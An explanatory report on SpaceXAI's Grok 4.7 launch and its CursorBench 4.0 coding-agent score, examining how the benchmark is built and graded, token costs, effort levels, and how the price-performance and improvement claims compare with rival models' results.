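# Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.0 and long coding tasks

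## Grok 4.7 and what SpaceXAI claimed for it

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write prose and computer code. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, released it on 21 September 2026. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports a score of 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks made by Cursor, a programming tools company that SpaceX had bought five weeks before the release. In the announcement's table, Fable 5.1, a model from the rival developer Anthropic, scored higher, at 51.8%. SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.7 "is at the frontier in price-performance" on this test, which means roughly that no other model in the comparison did as well for the same money or less.

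### The companies and the order of releases

Musk founded SpaceXAI in 2023 under the name xAI and merged it with SpaceX in February 2026 (Condon and O'Brien, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, 2026). The company took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). On 4 October Musk announced that he would rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The company adopted the new name that month. Grok 4.7 came out while the company was still called SpaceXAI.

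Cursor began as a code editor that suggested the next few lines to a programmer. The company says its software has since developed to the point where people can hand it whole pieces of work. In April 2026, its parent company, Anysphere, signed a partnership with SpaceX that included an option for SpaceX to buy the company. The technology site tbreak (2026) reported that SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June and completed the purchase, for $60 billion in stock, on 14 August. In its statement on the sale, Cursor said the main benefit was access to SpaceX's computing power, which would let Cursor train stronger models that are also cheaper to run.

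The two companies were training models together well before the sale closed. Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, was the first result, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. SpaceXAI promoted it largely on price. Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost" (Opus is a family of Anthropic models). SpaceXAI did not claim that it beat competitors' largest and newest models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, the date on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), and Grok 4.7 came forty days later. By then SpaceX owned both SpaceXAI, which developed the model, and Cursor, which had helped to train it and whose test supplied the headline score.

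### How a coding agent works

CursorBench tests models as coding agents. A coding agent works on software in a loop. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. For example, an agent asked to fix a fault in a payment page might search the project for the relevant code, open three files, change one of them and run the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. It stops when it judges the work finished, though that judgment may be wrong.

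A step is one turn of this loop, such as a command and its result, and long tasks take many steps. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 averaged 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1, which replaced 4.0 later in 2026.

A language model only produces text, so it relies on other software, called the harness, to open files and run tests. The harness carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. It also supplies the standing instructions and determines what the model sees at each step. The same model can therefore do better in one harness than in another, and a score on an agent test reflects both the model and the harness. SpaceXAI has its own harness for general office work, Grok Bot. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok Bot divides a complex job among several agents, which work in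 parallel and check each other's output.

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers charge one rate per token for input (what the model reads) and a higher rate for output (what it writes, usually including its reasoning). In agent work the input adds up quickly, because the model generally has to read the record of the task so far at every step. An agent that runs for 100 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each, reads 5 million tokens in total and writes 100,000. At $2 per million for input and $6 per million for output, the reading costs $10 and the writing 60 cents, before any discount the provider gives for recently processed text.

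A model's effort level sets how much it reasons before it acts. The levels relevant here are Low, Medium, High, Extra High (SpaceXAI writes "xHigh") and Max. More effort usually uses more tokens, which raises the cost, and often improves the score. One model can therefore have several scores on the same test, each at a different cost. SpaceXAI's figure of 46.3% is for Grok 4.7 at Extra High, while the 51.8% for Fable 5.1 is at Max.

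### What changed from Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI attributes Grok 4.7's abilities to two changes in training. The first is a new base model, larger than the one used for Grok 4.6. A base model is the result of the first phase of training, in which a language model learns general patterns from text. Deutscher points out that developers often reuse one base model for several releases. A larger model has more adjustable internal values in which to store what it learns, and it usually costs more to run.

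The second change was in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training. The model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic process grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of behavior that earned high grades more likely. In coding, the grade can depend on whether the program passes tests. SpaceXAI reports that the run was longer than Grok 4.6's, used harder tasks, and emphasized jobs that last many hours. Cursor gives nearly the same description and adds that the two companies trained the model jointly.

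One plausible reason to train on long problems is that mistakes accumulate over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that ruins the work, and never catches such errors, it will complete 110 steps without one only about a third of the time. At half that error rate, it will succeed nearly 60% of the time. The calculation is crude, since real errors vary in how much damage they do and an agent can repair many of them, but noticing and repairing errors clearly matters more as tasks get longer. A model that practices only on short problems gets little reward for discovering at step 80 that it misunderstood something at step 5.

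The improvements SpaceXAI reports fit this reasoning. It describes Grok 4.7 as better at verifying its own work and at managing longer context, which is all the text available to the model at a given step. Cursor lists a standard limit of 256,000 tokens and a long-context option of 500,000. A long coding session can fill that space with old files and command output, and the model then has to find the few parts that still matter. SpaceXAI also trained the model to work with the Grok Bot harness, but it links that change to conversation and general office work, not coding.

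Neither company's launch page gives figures for "larger" or "longer". The companies also don't report the separate effect of each change, which they could have measured by, for instance, testing the new base model with the old reinforcement learning. The launch results therefore don't show whether the practice on multi-hour problems caused the gain on CursorBench, or whether a bigger model would have gained as much without it.

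### Token prices

Grok 4.7 starts at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the same as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI also promises the same speed as Grok 4.6, but it does not explain how it kept price and speed unchanged with a larger model. A fast variant produces output twice as quickly at twice the price.

SpaceXAI set its prices beside those of two competitors, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

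| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $2 | $6 |
| Grok 4.6 | $2 | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

The announcement's subtitle is "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models," but SpaceXAI does not name those models. In the table, Grok 4.7's input tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the other price differences are larger. Its output costs less than a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's and about an eighth as much as Fable 5.1's. Rivals' prices are less stable than Grok's, or at least less consistently reported. In August, tbreak listed GPT-5.6 Sol's standard mode at $5 and $30, well above the prices SpaceXAI gave five weeks later.

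SpaceXAI based its price-performance claim on the average cost of a whole task on CursorBench, which counts every token the model used. Token price alone can be misleading, because a model with half the token price of another costs 50% more per task if it needs three times as many tokens.

### Which claim SpaceXAI made

A claim such as "Grok 4.7 is at the frontier on CursorBench" could mean that it has the highest score, the best score for its cost, or only a higher score than the previous Grok, and each meaning needs different evidence.

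SpaceXAI did not claim the highest score, and its own table showed Fable 5.1 ahead by 5.5 percentage points. The company described the model as a whole as "highly competitive in its class", which is modest for such an announcement, and did not define the class. Among the four models in the table, Grok 4.7 came first on two of the seven tests, one of electrical engineering and one of legal work. On the engineering test, though, it was behind GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that SpaceXAI left out of the table, as Deutscher noted.

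SpaceXAI did claim that Grok 4.7 was on the price-performance frontier for CursorBench. A result is on this frontier if no other tested result is better on score or cost without being worse on the other. Suppose model A solves 40% of the tasks at $2 per task, model B solves 50% at $10, and model C solves 38% at $5. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because A solves more tasks for less money. Grok 4.7 can therefore be on the frontier while Fable 5.1 outscores it, as long as Fable 5.1 costs more.

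Ties aside, being on the frontier means only that no competitor is both cheaper and higher-scoring. The cheapest model in any comparison is therefore always on the frontier, however badly it scores, and so is the highest-scoring one, however much it costs. A customer still has to decide whether the extra tasks that Fable 5.1 completes are worth its higher price, which depends on how much of a programmer's time a failed task takes up.

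The claim also depends on which models are compared. SpaceXAI supported it with a chart of score against average cost per task for five models: Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The chart does not include GPT-6 Astra, although SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.7 with it on other tests further down the same page. An older model can fall off the frontier when another model is added to the comparison or a competitor releases a new one, even if the older model's score and price stay the same.

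Some of the language around the launch makes it easy to confuse claims about cost with claims about capability. Cursor calls Grok 4.7 "a frontier model", which usually means one of the most capable models available, whatever its cost. Deutscher wrote that Grok 4.7's average cost per task "put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1", but the article does not give the CursorBench scores, so a reader could easily think that Grok 4.7 had beaten Fable 5.1 on the test itself.

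SpaceXAI claimed an improvement on the previous model. For CursorBench, it made the claim through the table, which lists Grok 4.6 at 40.4%, 5.9 points below Grok 4.7. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% at its August launch, but that was on CursorBench 3.2, an earlier version of the test whose scores can't be compared with those on version 4.0. Some of the 5.9-point gain may come from letting the new model reason for longer, because SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.7 at Extra High effort and listed Grok 4.6 at High. The announcement has no CursorBench result for the two models at the same setting.

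## What CursorBench 4.0 measures

CursorBench 4.0 tests how well a coding agent carries out real programming requests that are short, leave out many details and often need changes in several files. Cursor uses it to compare the models it offers to customers. According to the company's 11 March 2026 post *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, it combines CursorBench, an "offline" test on a prepared set of tasks, with "online" evidence about how developers fare with a model in the product.

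The most detailed account of the test is in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers one of Cursor's own models and was published the same month. Both documents describe version 3, but Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.0 still refers to "ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real Cursor sessions", so the basic method has probably stayed the same.

### From a work session to a task

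A task starts when an engineer asks Cursor's agent for something during ordinary work. The agent writes code, and the engineer corrects or accepts it and eventually commits it (saves it to the project's permanent history). Cursor can then trace the code back to the request with Cursor Blame, a tool named after "git blame", the standard command that lists who last changed each line of a file. According to Cursor's documentation, Cursor Blame also shows whether a line came from an autocomplete suggestion, the agent (and which model) or a person, and links the agent's lines to a summary of the conversation behind them.

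The essay *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains how Cursor turns this record into a test. The company collects and cleans up pairs of requests and committed solutions. The request becomes the task, and the engineer's solution serves as a reference answer. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cursor, gave a similar account on the forum Hacker News, saying that engineers record the questions they actually asked and the code changes they then submitted.

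Neither account explains the cleaning, which could make a large difference. An engineer often needs several messages to get the right result, and Cursor has to decide whether the tested agent sees only the first. The tracing also tends to miss jobs at which the agent failed completely, because an engineer who gave up and committed nothing left no code to trace. Some tasks probably come from another source, since work such as answering a question about a codebase need not produce any code.

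The sessions in version 3 came from Cursor's own engineering team. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* prints two tasks, and both involve software that runs or checks AI models. Two tasks are too few to show what the whole set contains, but engineers at an AI tools company presumably do more of this work than engineers at a bank or a game studio.

### Short requests, large changes

The best-known coding tests, the SWE-bench family, use issues from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An issue is a written report of a fault or a request for a feature. The agent gets the issue's text and a copy of the project, and the testers then run automatic checks on the agent's changes. People who write issues tend to explain the problem at more length than an engineer talking to an agent inside a project usually does, because they are often addressing strangers.

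According to Cursor, the median request in version 3 was 390 characters (roughly 65 words), while the medians for the public tests ranged from 1,185 to 3,055 characters. The median solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. Heloir Yan (2026) notes in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* that 161 of the 500 tasks in one of those versions, SWE-bench Verified, need a change of only one or two lines.

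CursorBench and public coding tests measure skills that overlap more than Heloir Yan suggests. Yan concludes that the skills are different because public tests reward the ability to follow a precise specification, while CursorBench rewards working out what a person meant. This describes the requests fairly, but an agent working on a GitHub issue still has to find the fault in an unfamiliar project, and Cursor later added tasks to its own test that are specifically about following instructions. Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent, also uses short requests. The task descriptions in its test are a third of the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, according to its *Introducing FrontierCode*.

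Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, described two CursorBench tasks in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article promoting the model Fable 5. In one, the whole request is a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) followed by the word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent can either challenge the mistake or follow it and make no progress.

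Vague requests make the test more realistic. They also make it harder to grade, because an agent may do something sensible that the engineer didn't have in mind, and somebody then has to decide whether it counts as correct.

### A published example

One of the printed tasks involves a program that runs a scoring job and retries it after a failure, up to a set limit. The engineer complains that the second and third attempts succeeded, yet the program still ended with a "failed after 3 attempts" error. The engineer points the agent to 35 lines of code and a folder of logs, and asks it to look for a bug and fix it.

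The obvious suspect is the retry loop in those 35 lines, but the cause is elsewhere. Before the program runs, a build tool called esbuild translates the code into an older form of JavaScript. The original code contains a newer keyword, "using", which tells the program to clean up a resource automatically when a block of code ends. Version 0.20.2 of esbuild translates this keyword incorrectly, with the following result:

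1. An attempt fails, and the translated code stores the error in a variable.
2. The next attempt succeeds, but the program has not reset the variable, so the old error is still there.
3. At the end of the block, the clean-up code finds the old error and raises it again, and the program treats the successful attempt as a failure.

The logs also contain warnings about unrelated services, which could mislead the agent. To solve the task, the agent has to match the logs to the code, ignore these warnings and consider that the code the computer runs may differ from the code the engineer wrote.

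An agent could plausibly fix the problem by installing a version of esbuild without the bug, changing a build setting so that esbuild leaves the keyword alone, or replacing the keyword with explicit clean-up code. A grader that compared the text of the agent's fix with the engineer's would reject most of these.

The second printed task is an investigation. An engineer has noticed that some AI replies repeat their opening words over and over, with each copy longer than the last, and wants to know how common this is. The agent has to write a program that recognizes the pattern in 954 saved replies, including a variant the engineer did not mention, and find the exact number. An exact count gives Cursor a definite answer to check, but it is a stricter standard than the request implied, since a close estimate would be enough for most people who want to know how common a fault is.

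### Running and grading the agent

For each task, Cursor sets up the codebase on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a full set of development tools and gives the agent the request. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a setup in which the agent can read and edit files, run commands, search the code by exact text or by meaning, and search the web. Cursor runs the agent in the same harness that customers use.

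The harness can greatly affect the score. *Position* (2026), a paper on the shortcomings of coding tests, argues that changing the harness or environment can move a score about as much as going from one model generation to the next. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* cites a larger change, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 78% on another test when a researcher moved it to a different harness. Grok 4.7's 46.3% is therefore evidence of how the model performs in Cursor, and customers who use it through other software might get better or worse results.

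Cursor grades the work with what the same essay calls an "agentic grader", an agent that can accept more than one correct answer. The grader also considers whether the new code follows the project's existing structure and conventions. It can approve a repair nobody foresaw, but it may also approve code that looks right and doesn't work, or mark down a good solution because it differs from the engineer's. Fixed automatic checks are more predictable, but they too can reject valid solutions if they depend on details the request never mentioned.

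Cursor runs every task several times for each model and combines the results, because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

### From version 3.0 to 4.0

Cursor replaces or extends the tasks every two to three months, partly to keep up with what developers ask of agents. The typical task more than doubled in size between the first version and version 3. The changelog on Cursor's leaderboard lists the later additions but has no dates, so the last column below gives the earliest use documented elsewhere.

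| Version | Tasks added | In use by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Editing, refactoring and bug fixing | March 2026 |
| 3.1 | Codebase understanding, bug finding, planning and code review | 18 May 2026 |
| 3.2 | Instruction following and advanced tool use | 12 August 2026 |
| 4.0 | Long tasks in editing, refactoring, investigation, understanding intent, managing jobs and design adherence | 21 September 2026 |

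The May date comes from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog that covered the launch of Cursor's Composer 2.5 model that day. SpaceXAI used version 3.2 for Grok 4.6 on 12 August and version 4.0 for Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Cursor probably introduced 4.0 between those dates, so the test was very new when SpaceXAI cited it in the Grok 4.7 announcement.

The categories in CursorBench 4.0 include refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Cursor doesn't define "managing jobs", but the category probably covers tasks such as running long commands and monitoring experiments. Cursor's researchers wrote in March that developers were increasingly asking agents to do this kind of work. "Design adherence" is less clear, and could mean keeping to a planned software structure or matching the intended look of a page.

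It is also unclear from the changelog whether Cursor replaced the old problems or added to them. Grok 4.6's score fell from 69.9% on version 3.2 to at most 41.4% on 4.0. If Cursor kept all the old tasks and Grok 4.6 did as well on them as before, the new tasks would have to make up about two-fifths of the set to lower the score that far, even if the model failed all of them. If it completed some, their share would have to be larger. Changes to the harness, the grading or the model's settings could account for part of the drop, but the long tasks very likely make up a large part of version 4.0.

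### What "long" means

Cursor calls the new problems "long-horizon", a common term for work that takes many actions, where later actions depend on earlier ones. Cursor sets no minimum length, but the leaderboard lists the average number of steps each model took. Grok 4.7 averaged 88 steps at Extra High effort.

That number depends at least as much on the agent as on the task. At Low effort, Grok 4.7 averaged only 40 steps on the same tasks. Across the models and settings on the leaderboard, the average ranges from 18 steps, for two models at Low effort, to 324, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at High. An agent takes fewer steps if it opens ten files in one step instead of one at a time, or if it gives up early. The average also doesn't show how much the count varies between tasks. Grok 4.7 might take around 88 steps on most tasks, or 40 on most and several hundred on a few.

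Cursor's researchers also record running time, the time between the request and the finished work, but the leaderboard doesn't include it. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, Grok 4.7 would need about 12 minutes to write the 70,141 tokens it averages per task. Reading and running commands would add more time, from a few seconds to hours if the project's tests are slow. A typical run may well take less than an hour, much shorter than the jobs of many hours that SpaceXAI emphasized in training. Version 4.0 also had a time limit, which Cursor raised in 4.1, so some of the slowest runs may have ended before the agent was done.

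Schmidt has tried much longer runs outside CursorBench. In one personal experiment, he asked an Anthropic model to land a rocket on the moon in a space-flight simulator and let it work for 12 to 16 hours.

A third measure is human working time, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the task. Researchers often prefer it because it doesn't depend on which agent is taking the test. Cursor reports no human times for CursorBench, and they can't be worked out from step counts, so Grok 4.7's 88 steps don't show that it can do work that would take a person a day, or even an hour. The esbuild fault might take an engineer a day to find and a minute to fix, while an agent that happened to think of the build tool early could finish in 20 steps. In the investigation task, reading 954 replies by hand could take days, but an engineer who wrote a script might finish in an afternoon.

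### Score, cost, tokens and steps

The leaderboard has four figures for each model at each effort level. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the results, describes them as a correctness score and the average cost, token use and number of steps per task.

| Quantity | What it measures | Grok 4.7 at Extra High |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Correctness over all tasks | 46.3% |
| Cost per task | Average price of all tokens used, at the provider's published rates | $6.01 |
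| Tokens per task | Average number of tokens, apparently only those the model writes | 70,141 |
| Steps per task | Average number of turns of the agent's loop | 88 |

Cursor calculates the cost of each task by pricing the tokens at the provider's rates for input, output, cache writes and cache reads. A cache temporarily stores text that the model has already processed. Providers may charge for putting text into it, and they usually charge much less for rereading that text than for processing it again. An agent rereads the record of its task at nearly every step, so cache prices greatly affect the total. The average cost includes failed tasks but not the time a programmer spends checking the result.

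Cursor revises the costs when prices change, as it did for several OpenAI and Anthropic models, so a model's cost can change without a new test run. Its researchers published median costs in March, but the leaderboard uses averages. A few very expensive runs raise an average much more than a median.

The token figure must leave out most or all of the input. Grok 4.7's 70,141 tokens would cost at most 42 cents, even if all of them were charged at the output price of $6 per million, but the reported cost is $6.01. The remaining $5.59 would pay for about 2.8 million input tokens at the standard rate of $2 per million. The actual number is probably higher, because much of the input would have come from the cache at a discount.

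The token count very likely includes the model's reasoning, because reasoning increases with the effort level and Grok 4.7 averages about 390 tokens per step at Low effort and about 800 at Extra High.

The score is less clearly defined. It could be the share of attempts that the grader passed, or an average of partial grades. Suppose one agent completes five of ten tasks and fails the rest, while another completes half of each task. Both would score 50% under partial grading, but the second would score zero if only complete solutions counted. The two methods can give very different results in practice. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested agents on building whole web products through a series of requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the individual test plans, but at most 65% of their finished products worked completely.

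The 46.3% could be the share of attempts that succeeded or a score that includes partial credit. Cursor's researchers call the result "accuracy", which usually means the share of correct answers, and they report cost and speed separately. In March they also had separate tests of how well a model followed instructions and handled ambiguous requests, graded with rubrics (lists of criteria). Cursor has since added instruction following and understanding intent to CursorBench itself, and if it kept the rubrics, some tasks may now give partial credit. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* lists code quality, efficiency and behavior alongside correctness, but it is unclear whether any of these count toward the headline figure. A share of successful attempts seems likelier for most tasks, but without confirmation from Cursor, it is safer to call 46.3% a score than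 to conclude that Grok 4.7 completed 46.3% of the tasks.

### What Cursor does not publish

Cursor keeps the tasks private, apart from the two in the Composer 2 report and the two that Schmidt described. Many of the tasks contain the company's own code, and developers could train models on a public set, which would make high scores less meaningful. But keeping the tasks private also prevents anyone outside the company from rerunning the test or checking whether a task was fair.

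The leaderboard and the technical report also omit the number of tasks and the share of each type. Public tests normally state their size. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The size affects how much a difference in scores means. If the score is the share of tasks completed, Grok 4.7's lead of 4.9 points over Grok 4.6, with both at Extra High effort, is about 5 tasks in a set of 100, or about 25 in a set of 500.

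Cursor has described its general approach to grading but not the rules. It doesn't name the model behind the grader, publish the criteria for any task, or report how often the grader agrees with human engineers. It also doesn't say how many times it runs each task or how long the time limit is.

The results also have no error bars, which would show how much a score might change if Cursor reran the test or drew a different set of tasks from the same kind of work. Cursor warns in a note under the results that they vary and that "small differences in scores may not be statistically meaningful", but it does not say what counts as small.

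## The scores of Grok 4.7, Grok 4.6 and rival models

Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, which was 4.9 percentage points above Grok 4.6's best score. This probably placed it third among the models Cursor had tested by the launch, behind two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and, by a very small margin, Opus 5. By 8 November, eight models were ahead of it.

Cursor tested both Grok models at four effort levels:

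| Effort level | Score, Grok 4.7 | Score, Grok 4.6 | Gap in points | Tokens per task, Grok 4.7 | Tokens per task, Grok 4.6 | Steps, Grok 4.7 | Steps, Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra High | 46.3% | 41.4% | +4.9 | 70,141 | 49,814 | 88 | 56 |
| High | 43.9% | 40.4% | +3.5 | 56,382 | 41,387 | 71 | 48 |
| Medium | 41.6% | 36.1% | +5.5 | 36,683 | 24,893 | 60 | 40 |
| Low | 33.1% | 33.4% | −0.3 | 15,677 | 16,307 | 40 | 32 |

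### The gain over Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's launch table shows a 5.9-point gain for Grok 4.7, but it compares Grok 4.7 at its best setting, Extra High, with Grok 4.6 at High. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, lists High as Grok 4.6's default setting.

Cursor had already published a score of 41.4% for Grok 4.6 at Extra High. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a page that records Cursor's results and when LLMReference saw them, lists that score under 10 September, eleven days before the launch. With that score in the table, the gap would have been 4.9 points, so about a sixth of the gain SpaceXAI reported came from its choice of setting.

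The gap between the two models is 3.5 points at High, 5.5 at Medium and 0.3 at Low. The High figure is the best guide for a customer who used Grok 4.6 at its default setting and kept it after switching. The models are level at Low, since a 0.3-point gap could easily disappear if Cursor ran the test again.

The result at Low is a little surprising, because Grok 4.7 has a larger base model, and a larger model usually does somewhat better even when it reasons very little. Grok 4.7 scores higher than Grok 4.6 only when it works for longer. That fits SpaceXAI's other change, reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours, better than it fits the increase in size. This evidence is weak, though, because SpaceXAI decides how much reasoning "Low" allows and may have set it differently for the two models.

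Effort level also matters more for Grok 4.7, whose score rises 13.2 points from Low to Extra High, compared with 8.0 for Grok 4.6. Most of Grok 4.7's rise comes between Low and Medium, where it gains 8.5 points and Grok 4.6 gains 2.7.

### How much of the gain came with more work

At Extra High, Grok 4.7 took 57% more steps than Grok 4.6 and wrote 41% more tokens. At High and Medium, it took about 50% more steps and wrote 36% to 47% more tokens. It wrote slightly fewer tokens only at Low, where it scored no better than Grok 4.6.

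Grok 4.7 needed about a quarter fewer tokens than Grok 4.6 to reach nearly the same score. At Medium, Grok 4.7 scored 41.6% with 36,683 tokens per task. Grok 4.6 got its best score, 41.4%, at Extra High with 49,814 tokens per task.

Grok 4.6 used 49,814 tokens at Extra High. With the same number of tokens, Grok 4.7 would score about 43.1%, based on a straight line between its Medium and High results. That is 1.7 points more than Grok 4.6, or roughly a third of the 4.9-point gain. The other two-thirds came with the extra tokens. This is only an estimate, because Cursor did not test Grok 4.7 at that amount.

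Grok 4.7 looks worse when the models are compared by steps. At an average of 40 steps per task, Grok 4.6 scored 36.1% (at Medium) and Grok 4.7 scored 33.1% (at Low). But Grok 4.7 writes less in each step, about 800 tokens at Extra High compared with 890 for Grok 4.6, and about 390 compared with 510 at Low. A single step can open a small file or rewrite a large one, so tokens are probably the better measure of effort for two models from the same family.

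The part of the gain that came with more tokens also matters, because extra steps only help if an agent uses them well. Grok 4.6 seems to have been getting less out of them. Going from High to Extra High, it wrote 20% more tokens and gained 1.0 point, while Grok 4.7 wrote 24% more and gained 2.4 points. If Grok 4.6 had continued to 70,000 tokens, it might have improved very little.

Grok 4.7 wrote 41% more tokens than Grok 4.6, so at the same speed customers wait longer for it to finish writing. A task that took Grok 4.6 a little over 8 minutes of writing would take Grok 4.7 nearly 12. Even so, the average cost per task at Extra High was almost the same for both models.

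### Grok 4.7's rank at the launch

LLMReference had recorded results for ten models on CursorBench 4.0 by 10 September. With Grok 4.7 added, and each model at its best setting, the order is:

| Place | Model | Developer | Setting | Score | Tokens per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Max | 51.8% | 117,236 | 128 |
| 2 | Opus 5 | Anthropic | Max | 46.6% | 85,384 | 106 |
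| 3 | Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | Extra High | 46.3% | 70,141 | 88 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Max | 41.7% | 42,944 | 99 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Max | 41.6% | 52,005 | 98 |
| 6 | Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | Extra High | 41.4% | 49,814 | 56 |
| 7 | GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | Max | 41.3% | 60,814 | 107 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | High | 39.6% | 162,565 | 324 |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | Max | 35.9% | 87,284 | 208 |
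| 10 | Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Max | 34.1% | 149,257 | 140 |
| 11 | Composer 2.5 | Cursor | Only one | 27.7% | 17,347 | 41 |

Third place is likely but not certain, because other models may have joined the list between 10 and 21 September. LLMReference first recorded two much stronger Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, on 5 October. It also recorded Grok 4.7 that day, two weeks after its release, so the Anthropic models may have joined the list before 5 October too. However, SpaceXAI's launch chart showed the older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which suggests that their successors had no results yet.

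LLMReference also leaves out some models. Two of these, Meta's Muse Wonder and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, scored higher than Grok 4.7 and were on Cursor's list by 22 October. If one or both were on the list at launch, Grok 4.7 ranked fourth or fifth.

Fable 5.1 has a large lead over Grok 4.7, even when the two models use similar numbers of tokens and steps. At High, Fable 5.1 scored 49.2% with 58,438 tokens and 77 steps, while Grok 4.7 scored 43.9% with 56,382 tokens and 71 steps. Even at Medium, Fable 5.1 scored 46.8% with 45,411 tokens, slightly above Grok 4.7's best result.

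Opus 5 was the closest competitor. Its two best results were 46.6% at Max and 46.1% at Extra High, compared with 46.3% for Grok 4.7. The two models were practically level, though Grok 4.7 wrote 18% fewer tokens than Opus 5 at Max. SpaceXAI included Opus 5 in its chart of scores and costs but not in the launch table, which showed one model well ahead of Grok 4.7 and one well behind it.

Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 points. Sol's much lower token use doesn't explain the gap, because Grok 4.7 at Medium scored almost the same as Sol at Max (41.6% and 41.7%) with fewer tokens and 60 steps, compared with Sol's 99. Grok 4.6 was nearly level with Sol. Places four to seven are within 0.4 points of each other, and Grok 4.7 moved SpaceXAI out of that group to the level of Opus 5.

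Comparing models at the same named setting would be misleading because the amount of work at that setting varies widely between models. At Extra High, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 24,729 tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote 87,294. Some developers also offer a Max setting, but Cursor lists none for either Grok model. Using each model's best result avoids this problem but ignores how much work the result took.

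### Why Grok 4.6 had scored 70.8% in August

Grok 4.6 ranked first on CursorBench a month before Grok 4.7 came out. On 21 August, Musk announced that it had the "#1 score on CursorBench" at Extra High effort, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). It scored 70.8%, ahead of Fable 5 (the predecessor of Fable 5.1) at 70.5% and Opus 5 at 70.0%. Cursor ran the tests, according to SpaceXAI's model card.

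That result was on version 3.2, before Cursor added the long tasks, so it can't be compared with the 41.4% that Grok 4.6 scored on version 4.0. Cursor had published results for version 4.0 by 10 September, less than three weeks after Musk's post.

Every model that took both versions lost more than 20 points. The table compares the version 3.2 scores, which for all models except Grok 4.6 come from the list Cursor had online on 28 July, with those on 4.0:

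| Model and setting | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 Extra High | 70.8% | 41.4% | −29.4 |
| Opus 5 Max | 70.0% | 46.6% | −23.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 67.2% | 41.7% | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Max | 64.9% | 41.3% | −23.6 |
| Sonnet 5 Max | 61.5% | 34.1% | −27.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Max | 61.1% | 35.9% | −25.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | −28.4 |

The differences can be compared with each other, because all seven models went through the same change of tasks.

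Grok 4.6's score fell the most. It was 0.8 points ahead of Opus 5 on CursorBench 3.2 and 5.2 points behind on 4.0. The harder tasks in 4.0 explain why all the scores fell, but not why Grok 4.6's fell further than the others.

Grok 4.6 may have been weaker at long tasks than at short ones. Its token use partly supports this. At Extra High it wrote 41,136 tokens per task on version 3.2 and 49,814 on 4.0, a rise of 21%. Opus 5 wrote 38% more on the new version, GPT-5.6 Sol 52% more, Sonnet 5 61% more and GPT-5.6 Terra 84% more. Composer 2.5, which lost nearly as many points as Grok 4.6, also wrote only 21% more. Both models may have stopped too early on tasks that needed more work. GPT-5.6 Luna fits this pattern less well, since it wrote no more than before but its steps rose from 61 to 208.

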